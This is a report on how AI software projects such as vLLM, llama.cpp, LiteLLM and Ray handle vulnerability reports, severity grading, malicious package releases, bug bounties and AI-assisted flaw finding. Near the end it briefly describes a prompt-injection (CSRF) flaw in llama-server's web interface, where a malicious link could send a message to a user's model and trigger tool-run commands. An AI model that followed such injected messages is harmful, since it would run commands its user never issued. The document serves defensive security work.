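# Vulnerability disclosure, dependency scanning and release controls for open-weight models and AI tooling

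## What AI projects publish and where an attack can enter

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (its trained parameters) anyone may download and run. Running it requires software that loads the weights, answers requests and connects the model to other programs. Much of this software is open source. Users get models from public model hubs and the software from public package registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The largest model hub, Hugging Face, has more than two million models (Nguyen, Le and Babar, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, 2026).

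Keeping that traffic safe involves three jobs. Vulnerability disclosure means handling reports of security flaws, from the first private message to the public notice. Dependency scanning means checking other people's code that a project relies on, and here also model files. Release controls limit who can publish a new version and let users check where a version came from. Ordinary software projects have done all this for years. AI projects use the same methods, but also have some file types and habits that the methods don't suit well.

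### What happens when someone runs a model

A developer who wants to run a chat model on a company server first downloads the model's repository from a hub. Its largest files hold the weights, which are long arrays of numbers. A configuration file gives the model's structure, such as its number of layers. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the numbered fragments that the model processes. A chat template turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens, with markers that show who is speaking.

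A model works badly with the wrong chat template. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of two models, fine-tuned from the same base, that mark the user's turn differently. The wrong markers would make either one drastically worse. A template is also a small program, written in Jinja, which allows "Python-like code" according to Hugging Face's *Template writing*.

Next the developer installs an inference library, such as vLLM or llama.cpp, which loads the weights and runs the model. Installing it also installs its dependencies, the packages it needs to work. An inference library can itself be a dependency of other software. According to *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, a report by the security company Cyera, llama.cpp is the engine inside Ollama, LM Studio, Jan, GPT4All and hundreds of smaller projects. A flaw in llama.cpp can therefore affect people who don't know they are using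 it.

Dependencies have their own dependencies, called transitive dependencies. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) measured 48 open-source projects that together cover the work from collecting data to serving a model. The projects list 4,664 packages directly, and including transitive dependencies brings the total to 11,508. For each line of code in the projects themselves, dependencies add nearly four more. Someone who only runs a model installs far less, since the 48 projects include tools for data collection and training. But the count leaves out graphics-processor drivers and the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components.

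Instead of installing a program themselves, many users download a container image, which bundles the program with the libraries and system files it needs. NVIDIA's guide *High-throughput serving for 30+ models, with continuous batching and an OpenAI-compatible API* uses a vLLM container on two linked machines, largely so that the user doesn't have to set up NCCL, the software graphics processors use to exchange data. But an image may combine layers from several publishers, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no single file lists everything inside.

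Applications often also use a gateway such as LiteLLM, which passes their requests on to many AI services and holds the access keys for all of them. The company Mozilla.ai argues in its post *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* that this makes gateways unusually valuable targets. The argument is sound, since one successful theft yields every key, though Mozilla.ai has an interest in making it because it offers a rival gateway.

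### Flaws in honest code and malicious releases

A vulnerability is an honest developer's mistake that an attacker can use. For example, vLLM once read messages between machines with pickle, a Python format that can run code when it is loaded. The US National Vulnerability Database records this flaw in *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*. The remedy for such a mistake is to report it to the maintainers, fix it, and publish a notice telling users to update.

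A malicious release is different because an attacker deliberately puts harmful code into a channel that users already trust. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* defines a supply chain attack in similar terms. Reading the source code may not reveal the attack. When attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026, the code on GitHub was clean and only the package on PyPI contained the malware. Defence depends on scanning packages, restricting who can publish them, and signing what they publish.

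Malware warnings also need to go out faster than vulnerability warnings. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains how the company handles both in its public database. For a vulnerability, human curators check the package name, affected versions and severity before they publish a reviewed entry. GitHub publishes malware warnings without human review, because a delay of several days would give attackers more time to steal credentials. It accepts that some of these warnings will be wrong. To avoid publishing large numbers of false warnings, it stops an entire import if the number of warnings exceeds a cap, and it can undo a batch in one step.

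Databases label vulnerabilities with IDs that begin with CVE and malicious packages with IDs that begin with MAL, as Douglas explains in *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (2026). The MAL entries come from a collection run by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The collection includes hijacked packages and look-alikes but excludes vulnerability reports. Both kinds of entry use the same data format, so a scanner can look up a package in both sets at once.

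The two remedies conflict for users. Installing a new version quickly protects them from vulnerabilities in the old one, but waiting a few days gives somebody time to notice if the release is malicious. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends waiting in general, with an exception for security fixes. Users of a single project can need both remedies in the same year. LiteLLM also had ordinary vulnerabilities, two of which *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported in October.

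### The basic terms

A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability. CVE-2026-34159 identifies a flaw in llama.cpp's RPC backend, the component that lets one machine hand calculations to another. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* (2026), anyone who could reach the backend's network port could run code on the machine without logging in. An advisory is the published notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. The NVD entry links to llama.cpp's advisory and states that the flaw affects versions before b8492, which fixes it.

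CVSS is a scoring scheme that rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, scores this llama.cpp flaw 9.8, or critical, in *CVE-2026-34159* (2026). A high score means that an attack would do great damage, whether or not anyone is attacking. To find out which vulnerabilities have known exploitation, maintainers check the KEV catalog kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In August 2026 CISA warned that attackers were using a flaw in Ray, a framework for spreading machine-learning work over many processors, and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. That flaw scored 9.4, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026). Another llama.cpp flaw, from November, scored almost as high, at 9.3, but came with no such deadline. It was absent from CISA's list on the day it was published, according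 to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026).

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice any change gives a different one. With SHA-256, a common method, the word "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. A user who has the right hash can therefore tell whether a download of any size is the intended file.

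A digital signature also identifies the publisher. The publisher computes it from the file with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. If a lab signs its weights and someone later alters one number in the copy on the hub, the check fails. A file can pass both checks and still be harmful if the publisher was careless or an attacker altered it before the publisher signed it.

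A token is a secret string that lets anyone who holds it act as an account. A program can use a PyPI token stored on a maintainer's laptop to upload a new version of the maintainer's package, and so can a thief who copies the token.

Continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) uses automated jobs to test, build and publish software. For example, when a maintainer marks a new version on GitHub, GitHub's machines can run the tests, build the package and upload it to PyPI. The part that produces and publishes a version is called the release pipeline, and it needs credentials. Cesarano and Monperrus note that one such system may build container images, publish Python packages and export models.

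### A map of the entry points

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for protecting software against tampering on its way to the user. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* follows that route from the producer to the person who installs the program and gives a known case for most steps. The table below adapts it to AI projects. The event-stream, Codecov, SolarWinds and Browserify cases come from SLSA. None of them began in an AI project, but the same attack methods apply to AI projects unchanged.

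| Point of entry | What an attacker does there | Known case |
|---|---|---|
| The channel for reports | Learns of a flaw before users have the fix | By Real Python's account, attacks now arrive within hours of a fix and sometimes before it |
| A dependency | Gets harmful code into a package that the project installs | event-stream: an attacker in control of a minor dependency published a malicious version with no matching change in the source |
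| The model file | Uploads a model that runs code on the machine that loads it | About a hundred such models on Hugging Face, which researchers disclosed in February 2024 |
| A maintainer's account | Publishes under the project's name | Codecov: an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place from which users download |
| The release pipeline | Alters the program during the build | SolarWinds: an implant on the build platform added malicious behaviour to each build |
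| The registry or hub | Offers a look-alike under a similar name | Browserify: an attacker uploaded a malicious package with almost the same name |
| The user's update rule | Counts on machines that install each new version at once | PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the latest version |

The first row is an addition to SLSA, which deals with tampering and has no entry for the channel outsiders use to report flaws. That channel is often a public discussion page. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2025), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected about 2.2 million posts from AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub. Roughly 1% contained an explicit term such as "vulnerability" or "CVE". A language model they trained to find security posts marked 312,868, or 14%, as being about security. They tested the model on only 100 hand-labelled posts, so the 14% is rough. Even so, maintainers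 who search for the obvious words will probably miss most posts about security, which attackers can also read.

PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers steal tokens from developers who have installed a bad version of a package, then use those tokens to publish bad versions of the developers' own packages. A careless update rule in one project can therefore give attackers a maintainer's account in another. Defending one point of entry also does not protect the others. If an attacker controls the release pipeline, for example, the legitimate system will put valid signatures on malicious files.

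### What sets AI projects apart

Opening some model files, including pickle files, can run a program, and a model's repository may contain code that runs at load time. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists other ways to attack a model. An adapter, a small add-on set of weights, can change a model's behaviour while the base weights stay the same, and an altered tokenizer can change how dangerous text reaches the model. People do use suspect files. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took 16,977 Hugging Face models that one company's scanner had flagged as unsafe and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) named in public code on GitHub. The study takes the scanner's flags as given, so these counts include any false alarms.

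Graphics processors need a lot of driver and communication software, so many users rely on a shared container image. When the publisher of a base image updates it, every training job and server that takes the new image changes too. Cesarano and Monperrus add that a new driver can alter the numbers a model produces. An operator who has tested a model carefully therefore has a reason few web developers share to put off a security update.

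Releases also come very fast. NVD published one llama.cpp flaw on 1 April 2026, fixed in build b8492, and another on 26 November, fixed in b12658. If both fixes came out near those dates, the build number rose by about 17 a day. The second flaw is in the same RPC component as the first and affects builds from b11450 onward, so it was introduced after the first was fixed. Someone who updated in April and kept installing new builds would have installed the second flaw.

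Attacks can also enter through the network. The developers of many AI servers assume that only trusted machines can reach them. vLLM's *Security* documentation page for version 0.16.0 calls the traffic between machines "insecure by default" and tells operators to isolate it. Operators can set an access key, but it protects only addresses that begin with /v1. Anyone who can reach the server can still run the model through another address, or pause it for everyone. The llama.cpp developers told users in *SECURITY.md* not to run the project's RPC backend or server on untrusted networks. Such statements are part of a project's threat model, which describes the attackers and uses the project does and does not protect against.

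Users do not always comply. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, has no login, and LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 copies open to anyone on the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, which reports a wider scan done with the internet-mapping company Censys, counted 175,000. The totals probably differ so much because LeakIX counted only servers that it had found to need no login. According to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*, 48% of the 175,000 could call tools, so the model could run code or use other services. Keeping a service off the internet is not a complete defence. With the Ray flaw, if a developer visited a malicious website, the attacker could use the browser to reach the Ray service on the developer's own machine.

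Weights are the hardest part to check. A reviewer can read source code, but nobody can tell from a file of weights how the model will behave. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that weights also cannot be verified by rebuilding them. An outsider can rebuild much ordinary software from its source and compare hashes to detect tampering, but training does not repeat exactly. Small differences in timing and rounding add up over millions of steps, so even a second run without tampering gives different weights and a different hash. A matching hash therefore shows that the user has the file the lab released, but not that the training was free of interference.

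Security problems in AI projects are also harder to fix. In the 2025 study, Nguyen and colleagues closely read 753 of the security discussions and found that dependency conflicts and unsafe file loading were among the most frequent problems. Fixes were scarce and often indirect for problems in the models and data themselves, such as harmful output or leaks of sensitive data.

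## Receiving and grading a vulnerability report

Few of the security problems people raise in AI projects get a formal record. Only 320 of the security discussions Nguyen and colleagues identified on GitHub and Hugging Face linked to a CVE. Many of the rest were probably questions or complaints that didn't need one. But someone who finds a real flaw needs a private way to report it, and the maintainers then have to decide whether it is a vulnerability and how urgent it is.

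### The parts of an intake process

Most projects start the reporting process with a SECURITY.md file in the repository. According to *Exploring the SECURITY.md in the Dependency Chain* (2025), these files tend to cover where to send a report, how soon to expect a reply, when the reporter may publish, and which flaws are in scope. The file takes little effort to write, but outsiders often have to ask for it. *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects* (Kanaji, Reid and colleagues, 2025) found that 79.5% of 711 GitHub issues about SECURITY.md were requests to add one.

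vLLM has a file, a form and a team. vLLM's *Security Policy* directs reporters to a private form on GitHub, where the public can't see the report. A vulnerability management team takes over from there, and vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* sets out its duties. The team triages the report, which means deciding whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. It then works out a fix with the reporter and the maintainers, drafts the advisory, and arranges for the fix and the advisory to come out together. It prefers to keep all discussion on the report itself, so that there is one record. For urgent cases the page gives the addresses of four members, up from two in an older version.

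vLLM doesn't promise a reply within any set time. LiteLLM does: its founders have committed to answering advisories sent through GitHub within five business days. A deadline like that helps because a reporter who hears nothing can't tell a slow team from a lost message, and may publish. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18581* (2026) describes a crash in llama.cpp's template parser for which an exploit was already public. The finder had told the project through an issue and had received no response.

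The last part is a threat model. vLLM's policy links to the security guide, which warns that traffic between machines is insecure, so a reporter who has read the guide won't spend time proving it.

The table compares vLLM's policy with those of PyTorch 2.6, llama.cpp in early 2026, Ollama 0.9, and RAPIDS (NVIDIA's set of data-science libraries).

| Project | Where to report | Time limits | What the maintainers exclude |
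|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Private GitHub form | None given | No list in the policy, which links to the security guide |
| PyTorch | Private GitHub form | None given | Everything under "Using PyTorch Securely", including running untrusted models |
| llama.cpp | Private GitHub form | Asks reporters to wait at least 90 days before publishing | Server crashes, the web interface, experimental features, untrusted models |
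| Ollama | E-mail | Asks for "sufficient time" | No list |
| NVIDIA RAPIDS | NVIDIA's web form, encrypted e-mail or private GitHub form | Promises an acknowledgement, with no deadline | No list |

Hugging Face has taken reports about its Transformers library by e-mail. The library's maintainers advise users to prefer file formats that hold no code, and to read any code in a model's repository before running it.

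The policies also differ in what a report must contain. Ollama's maintainers ask for steps to reproduce the flaw, while NVIDIA asks for a working example and a statement of the impact. llama.cpp's maintainers may close any report without a working proof of concept (a script or file that triggers the flaw).

Many AI companies have no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (2025) examined 679 open-source projects, not limited to AI, and found that e-mail was still the main reporting route. Some contributors published flaws openly even when maintainers had asked for private reports. Projects without a SECURITY.md file also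 had lower OpenSSF security scores, but that result is partly circular because the scoring tool gives points for having a security policy. Neither study measured how quickly maintainers respond.

### vLLM's four severity grades

vLLM's team sorts each accepted report into one of four grades. A flaw is critical if a remote attacker can run code or take full control with no login and no action by a user. These flaws generally score 9.0 or more on CVSS. High, from 7.0 to 8.9, covers similar damage that depends on unusual conditions or some existing trust, such as code execution that works only when several machines share the job. Moderate, from 4.0 to 6.9, covers crashes and partial disruption without code execution or a data breach. Low is for small leaks and for weaknesses with negligible effect.

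The team also weighs past cases, affected versions and common defaults, so the number alone doesn't determine the grade. Developers then fix flaws graded critical or high in private, under an embargo, and those graded moderate or low in public pull requests.

Some maintainers grade vulnerabilities without a CVSS score. curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data, also has four grades, but its founder writes that "we basically don't believe in CVSS scoring" (Stenberg, 2026).

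The number comes from a short calculation. In version 3.1 of CVSS, for a flaw whose damage stays within the affected component, the score is the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each scored 0 for no loss and 0.56 for a high loss. V is 0.85 if the attack works across the internet, 0.62 if the attacker must be on a neighbouring network and 0.55 if it works only on the machine itself. K is 0.77 for an attack that needs no special conditions. P is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account and 0.62 if an ordinary account is enough. U is 0.85 if the attack needs no action by a user and 0.62 if it does.

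### Grading three reports

Suppose the maintainers of an inference server receive three reports on the same morning.

One reporter has found that a single web request, sent without an access key, can make the server run any command. The losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all high, so the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The total rounds up to a CVSS score of 9.8, which is critical on vLLM's scale. The maintainers should still check which port the request goes to. If it works only on the private network between machines, the attack vector value, V, falls to 0.62 and the score to 8.8. This matches vLLM's definition of high severity, which gives multi-machine deployments as an example.

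Another reporter has sent a model file that runs code when the server loads it. The damage is the same, but the code runs on the user's machine and only after someone chooses to load the file. With V at 0.55 and U at 0.62, the score is 7.8, which is high. The maintainers may still reject the report if the user had to switch on an option that allows code from the model's repository, because the server then worked as the user configured it. The case for a high grade is strong if the code runs under default settings or in a mode that the project advertises as safe.

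The remaining report describes a request that crashes the server. Only availability is lost, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60, and the total score is 7.5. That falls in vLLM's range for high, but vLLM's written definition puts crashes under moderate. The team would have to use its judgement, and moderate seems right for a server that an operator can restart. If the attacker needs an access key, the score drops to 6.5, which is in the moderate range. llama.cpp's maintainers wouldn't treat the report as a vulnerability and would ask the reporter to open an ordinary public issue.

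To grade a report of a server crash, a maintainer needs to know what caused it. In January 2026, Debian's *llama.cpp* (2026) relayed a report about llama.cpp's server, which didn't check that a numeric setting in requests was positive. A negative value made the server write outside the memory it had set aside. Such a write can crash the program, but it can also let an attacker run code. A maintainer who looks no further than the crash could publish a critical flaw as an ordinary bug.

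### Who is responsible for an untrusted model

PyTorch's maintainers take one side of the dispute, writing that "Pytorch models are programs". On this view, loading a stranger's model means running a stranger's program, and the result is no more a flaw in PyTorch than a harmful script is a flaw in Python. Maintainers can't patch the behaviour without removing a feature that people use, and every report about it takes time from other work. Vulnerability database operators sometimes accept this argument. For example, GitLab's *PyTorch* lists an advisory about PyTorch's system for calls between machines. The advisory has since been withdrawn because it described "known functionality".

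llama.cpp's maintainers moved in the same direction on 11 January 2026, when they merged a change to narrow what they consider a vulnerability. ngxson (2026), the maintainer who proposed it, argued that for the server the programme should cover only deployment on a public network, and not its use as a desktop app. The resulting text is hard to apply. In llama.cpp's *Security Policy* the server is on the list of covered parts. But the policy also contains the warning about untrusted networks, and the maintainers add that nothing in that part counts as a vulnerability. A reporter with a network attack on the server could find support for either answer. In practice the maintainers have been less strict, since they published an advisory for the RPC flaw described earlier, although the same warning covers that component.

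The opposing argument is that users follow defaults. Nguyen and colleagues describe a mismatch of responsibility in the applications they studied. The frameworks' safety controls are often optional, or invisible at the line of code that loads the model. Model hubs flag dangerous models, but the warning doesn't appear there either. The application's developer then passes the model's name to the loader without a check. If each party expects another to check, a policy that assigns the risk to users protects few of them.

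Much of the disagreement over whether code execution on loading is a vulnerability goes away once a project has promised safe loading. PyTorch has a restricted loading mode meant to accept only weights, and when researchers found a way to run code through it, the maintainers treated this as a vulnerability and fixed it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two frameworks that claimed to load models safely. Each flaw let a model run code on loading and received a CVE. "Models are programs" is a reasonable defence for a loader that openly runs code, but a poor one for a loader that developers advertise as safe and a weak one for a loader that runs code by default without telling anybody.

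The same argument arose over network access in Ray. Anyscale, which develops Ray, designed it without a login because it assumed operators would keep it on a trusted network. In 2023 security researchers reported that anyone who could reach the interface for submitting jobs could run code. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2023-48022 and a severity score of 9.8. Anyscale disputed the entry because Ray is meant to run submitted code. Many scanners didn't report the disputed entry, so operators with exposed servers often got no warning. In March 2024 the security company Oligo revealed that attackers had been taking over such servers for months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The attackers stole credentials and used the servers' processors to mine cryptocurrency.

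Anyscale responded with a tool that checks whether a Ray server is open to the internet, but in November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign that exploited the same weakness. That month, Ray 2.52 added token-based authentication, which operators had to turn on. CISA's August 2026 warning was about a different Ray flaw.

Anyscale was right that Ray worked as designed, but the dispute removed the warning that operators needed. Oligo calls such a flaw a "shadow vulnerability". Oligo's *More Models, More ProbLLMs* describes six flaws in Ollama, of which the maintainers fixed four and disputed two. A project can reject the label "vulnerability" and still publish a clear notice about the dangerous setting, which would give scanners and operators something to act on.

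### Bug bounties

huntr, a bug bounty platform, pays people who report flaws in AI software. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 2,888 huntr vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components for language models. Five researchers reviewed them and found that only 116, about 4%, specifically involved language models. Most of the rest were familiar mistakes in handling file paths, saved objects and logins. An ordinary web security engineer could therefore grade most of the reports an AI project receives.

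LiteLLM started a bounty after the attack on its releases in March 2026. Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, give the payments:

| Grade | Payment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | $1,500–$3,000 | Compromise of the supply chain |
| High | $500–$1,500 | Access to protected data without logging in |

The table leaves out attacks by someone who already holds a valid access key, so people who report such flaws would earn nothing. Two of the three flaws that Dholakia and Jaffer announced in the same post were of this type, and both were rated high. One let any key holder change the gateway's settings and from there take over an administrator's account. A company that gives keys to hundreds of employees has good reason to worry about such flaws.

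LiteLLM says the bounty led to the discovery of CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in the code that checks access keys. An attacker could use it to inject commands into the database. NVIDIA has no bounty programme and offers public credit instead.

### Low-quality reports written with AI

Payment also attracts people who submit guesses in the hope of being paid, and language models have made those guesses easy to produce. curl isn't an AI project, but its maintainers have documented the problem better than most. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, describes how curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried to discourage such reports. He added a question to the submission form about whether reporters had used AI, but after three or four honest answers people stopped admitting it. He banned reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. By January 2026 fewer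 than 5% of reports described a real vulnerability, and curl ended its bounty.

Within three months the junk reports had stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported that curl's maintainers were confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, slightly above the level before AI. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all of them showed signs of AI use. curl stopped paying for reports at nearly the same time as better models arrived, so its figures alone can't show which caused the improvement. But maintainers of more than twenty other projects described the same change in an informal poll by Stenberg, which suggests that better models caused much of it.

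A larger study, *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It analysed 120,918 public bug reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. Two language models labelled every report, and human reviewers examined those on which the models disagreed. The share of reports with AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Among AI-involved reports on which maintainers reached a verdict, the valid share rose by about five percentage points a quarter. The 8.3% is probably too low, since people who hid their use of AI were counted as not having used it. The study covers all kinds of bugs in public trackers, so its rates may not apply to private security reports.

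The odds that a report was valid were 2.25 times as high when AI helped to reproduce the bug and 1.42 times as high when it helped to diagnose it. There was no such gain when AI helped to write the text. AI-made reproducers still needed checking, because maintainers rejected 23.5% of them, compared with 5.1% of others. Liu and colleagues then verified and submitted 53 bugs they had found with AI. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected two and had yet to decide on the other 14.

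These results favour rules that require evidence over rules that restrict AI use. llama.cpp's maintainers require a proof of concept and refuse reports written entirely by AI. The first rule is easy to enforce, but the second relies on reporters being honest, which had already failed at curl. Many projects are still experimenting with their AI policies. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined the policies of 281 popular projects and found ten different countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions. Maintainers had already revised about half of the dedicated AI policies at least once.

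### Too many real flaws

Better reports left maintainers with more work. On a security mailing list in April 2026, Jeremy Stanley described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. By late May, curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026).

Some of the large volume of reports comes from AI companies. Anthropic runs a programme in which its Claude models search open-source code for flaws (Anthropic, 2026). By 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic and the firms had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 (71%) and fixed 629 (12%). In May they had fixed 97 of 1,596 (6%), according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability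 disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Maintainers are fixing a larger share than before, but the number of unfixed reports has roughly tripled since May.

The 94.2% figure includes duplicates of known bugs and findings that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). It covers only findings that the firms reviewed, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without that review. The security company VulnCheck compared an earlier version of the dashboard with its own detailed ledger and found 421 fixes in one and 202 in the other. Anthropic has since removed many duplicates, which made its November total of reports lower than October's.

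A report may also describe a real bug that is not a vulnerability. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* covers curl's experience with another Anthropic service, which scans projects that sign up. On 5 November, the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five (11%) and graded them all low. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, three to be no bug at all and one to be completely wrong, with a suggested fix that would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 pointed to a real problem, a rate close to what the outside firms had found, but only five were vulnerabilities by curl's standard. Although curl had recently raised that standard, which lowered the count, the scanner was still much better at finding mistakes than at grading them.

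OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits tried to reduce the work each report creates for maintainers. In their programme, Patch the Planet, an engineer spends a week on one project, using OpenAI's models to search for flaws. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers check the findings before the maintainers see them and help to write the fixes. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported 37 merged changes by 22 June. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* gives later totals of 2,055 issues reported, 679 patches written and 472 merged across 72 codebases. Even with the engineers' help, about two-thirds of the reported issues had no patch.

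The maintainers' comments that Trail of Bits chose to publish were enthusiastic. One maintainer wrote that other AI-generated reports usually find a real bug but are "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". curl's maintainers saw the same weakness in the scanner. A clear threat model gives both people and models something to check a finding against. The yield varied a lot between projects. At curl, the week produced 22 issues, and the maintainers were treating one as a confirmed vulnerability when Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, wrote about it. At LiteLLM, the engineers helped triage reports from independent researchers as well as their own findings.

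According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, maintainers fix only 5–26% of the reports that outsiders send in bulk, as was the case before language models. The fix rates for Anthropic (12%) and Patch the Planet (23%) fall within that range. Both programmes are still running, so their rates may rise, but so far finding more flaws has mostly added to the backlog of unfixed reports.

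Some maintainers have responded by closing the private channel. *Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation*, a researcher's page on Hugging Face, quotes a llama.cpp notice that e-mails will be ignored and that people should submit fixes publicly. The researcher planned to go through huntr instead, which offers a $1,500 bounty for flaws in llama.cpp's underlying library. In July 2026, *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)* (Corona, 2026) described a flaw that let a malicious link send a message to the user's model and, if the user had allowed tools to run without confirmation, execute commands. Corona had filed it as a public issue, as the project's instructions requested, though that request may only reflect the older rule that excludes the web interface. Cyera had more serious findings and couldn't complete the disclosure process with the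 maintainers. It obtained CVE numbers from VulnCheck instead, and when five of the ten flaws it had found were still unpatched on 1 June, it wrote and published patches itself.

curl's maintainers closed their channel for a month. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg called it possibly their best decision in a long while. They had time for features and documentation again, and no emergency came up. Stenberg expected no harm to users but acknowledged that it was too early to know. The reports kept coming afterwards: the October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and by November the maintainers had confirmed 81 in 2026.

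The curl maintainers have since begun to handle more reports in public. Each of the scanner's 45 findings became an open issue on GitHub, marked for assessment until the maintainers graded it, and anyone could comment or propose a fix. Attackers can read those issues too, but Stenberg assumes that someone else with a capable model would have found the same flaws if curl hadn't asked for the scan, and secrecy protects less when many people can make the same discovery. This argument is strongest for minor flaws. curl withheld details of the most serious flaw in October until the fix was ready.

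## Fixing a flaw and telling users

Once maintainers confirm a flaw, they have to fix it and get the fix to users who may never look at the project's page. Publishing the fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so maintainers have to decide who learns of it first and how long everyone else waits.

### The steps from report to advisory

Maintainers usually fix serious flaws in private. On GitHub, they can turn a private report into a draft advisory and attach a copy of the code that only invited people can open. GitHub blocks automated test services from accessing these copies to keep the flaw secret, so maintainers have to run their tests elsewhere.

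vLLM's team, which keeps only critical and high flaws private, fixes the rest in public because they don't let anyone run code or steal much data, and because a public fix gets reviewed and adopted faster. The team can depart from the rule, for instance when attackers are already using a flaw.

The patch may be only a few lines long. LiteLLM's gateway checks each caller's access key against a database. Versions with CVE-2026-42208 pasted the key into the text of the database query, so a caller could send a fake key that contained extra commands, an attack called SQL injection. The repaired version passes the key as a separate value, which the database never treats as a command. Anyone who compares the two versions can see which query changed and guess why.

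While they test the fix, the maintainers can request a CVE number from within the draft advisory on GitHub, which has the authority to assign one. They then release the fixed version and publish the advisory.

The advisory for CVE-2026-42208 contains most of what a user needs. OSV's *LiteLLM has SQL Injection in Proxy API key verification* (2026) reproduces it from GitHub's database. The advisory lists the affected versions (1.81.16 to 1.83.6), the fixed version (1.83.7) and what an attacker could do. It also names a setting that blocks the route to the faulty query, for people who can't upgrade immediately. Dholakia and Jaffer added a way to search the proxy database's history for signs of an attack, which was useful because upgrading fixes the flaw but doesn't recover a stolen key.

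Some users can't move to the newest version quickly because it also changes other things. For them, maintainers make backports, which add the fix to an older line of versions without changing anything else. LiteLLM's *20 posts tagged with "security"* describes a flaw that let attackers bypass the login on servers with certain settings. LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.84.0, then released a further improvement separately for four lines of versions. Users who stopped at 1.84.0 had the main fix but not the improvement.

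### Who hears before the public

Some projects tell selected organisations about a fix before releasing it. Red Hat, for example, ships vLLM inside its own products and has to rebuild and test those products before its customers can get the fix. A few days' notice lets a distributor publish its own update on the same day as the project.

vLLM introduced such a policy in August 2025. Sidhpurwala (2025), in *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*, announced that it was open only to distributors of open-source operating systems. vLLM has since widened it. Any organisation that ships or uses vLLM can now apply if it has a large internal deployment, an established security team, or a record of regular contributions to the project. Members get a private e-mail, typically a few days before the release. vLLM can drop a member that publishes anything early.

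vLLM's wider rules suit a program that many companies run on their own servers, but they also change the purpose of early notice. Distributors use it to prepare updates for other people, while a company with a large deployment uses it to protect itself. A small start-up that meets none of the conditions has to wait for the public release. The policy also allows early notice of moderate flaws, which is odd because vLLM normally fixes those in public pull requests that attackers can read too.

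### CVE-2026-42208 day by day

Tencent's YunDing Security Lab found CVE-2026-42208 and reported it through LiteLLM's bug bounty. Dholakia and Jaffer's account doesn't date the report, so outsiders can't tell how long the repair took. They released the fix before the advisory so that users could install it when they read about the flaw.

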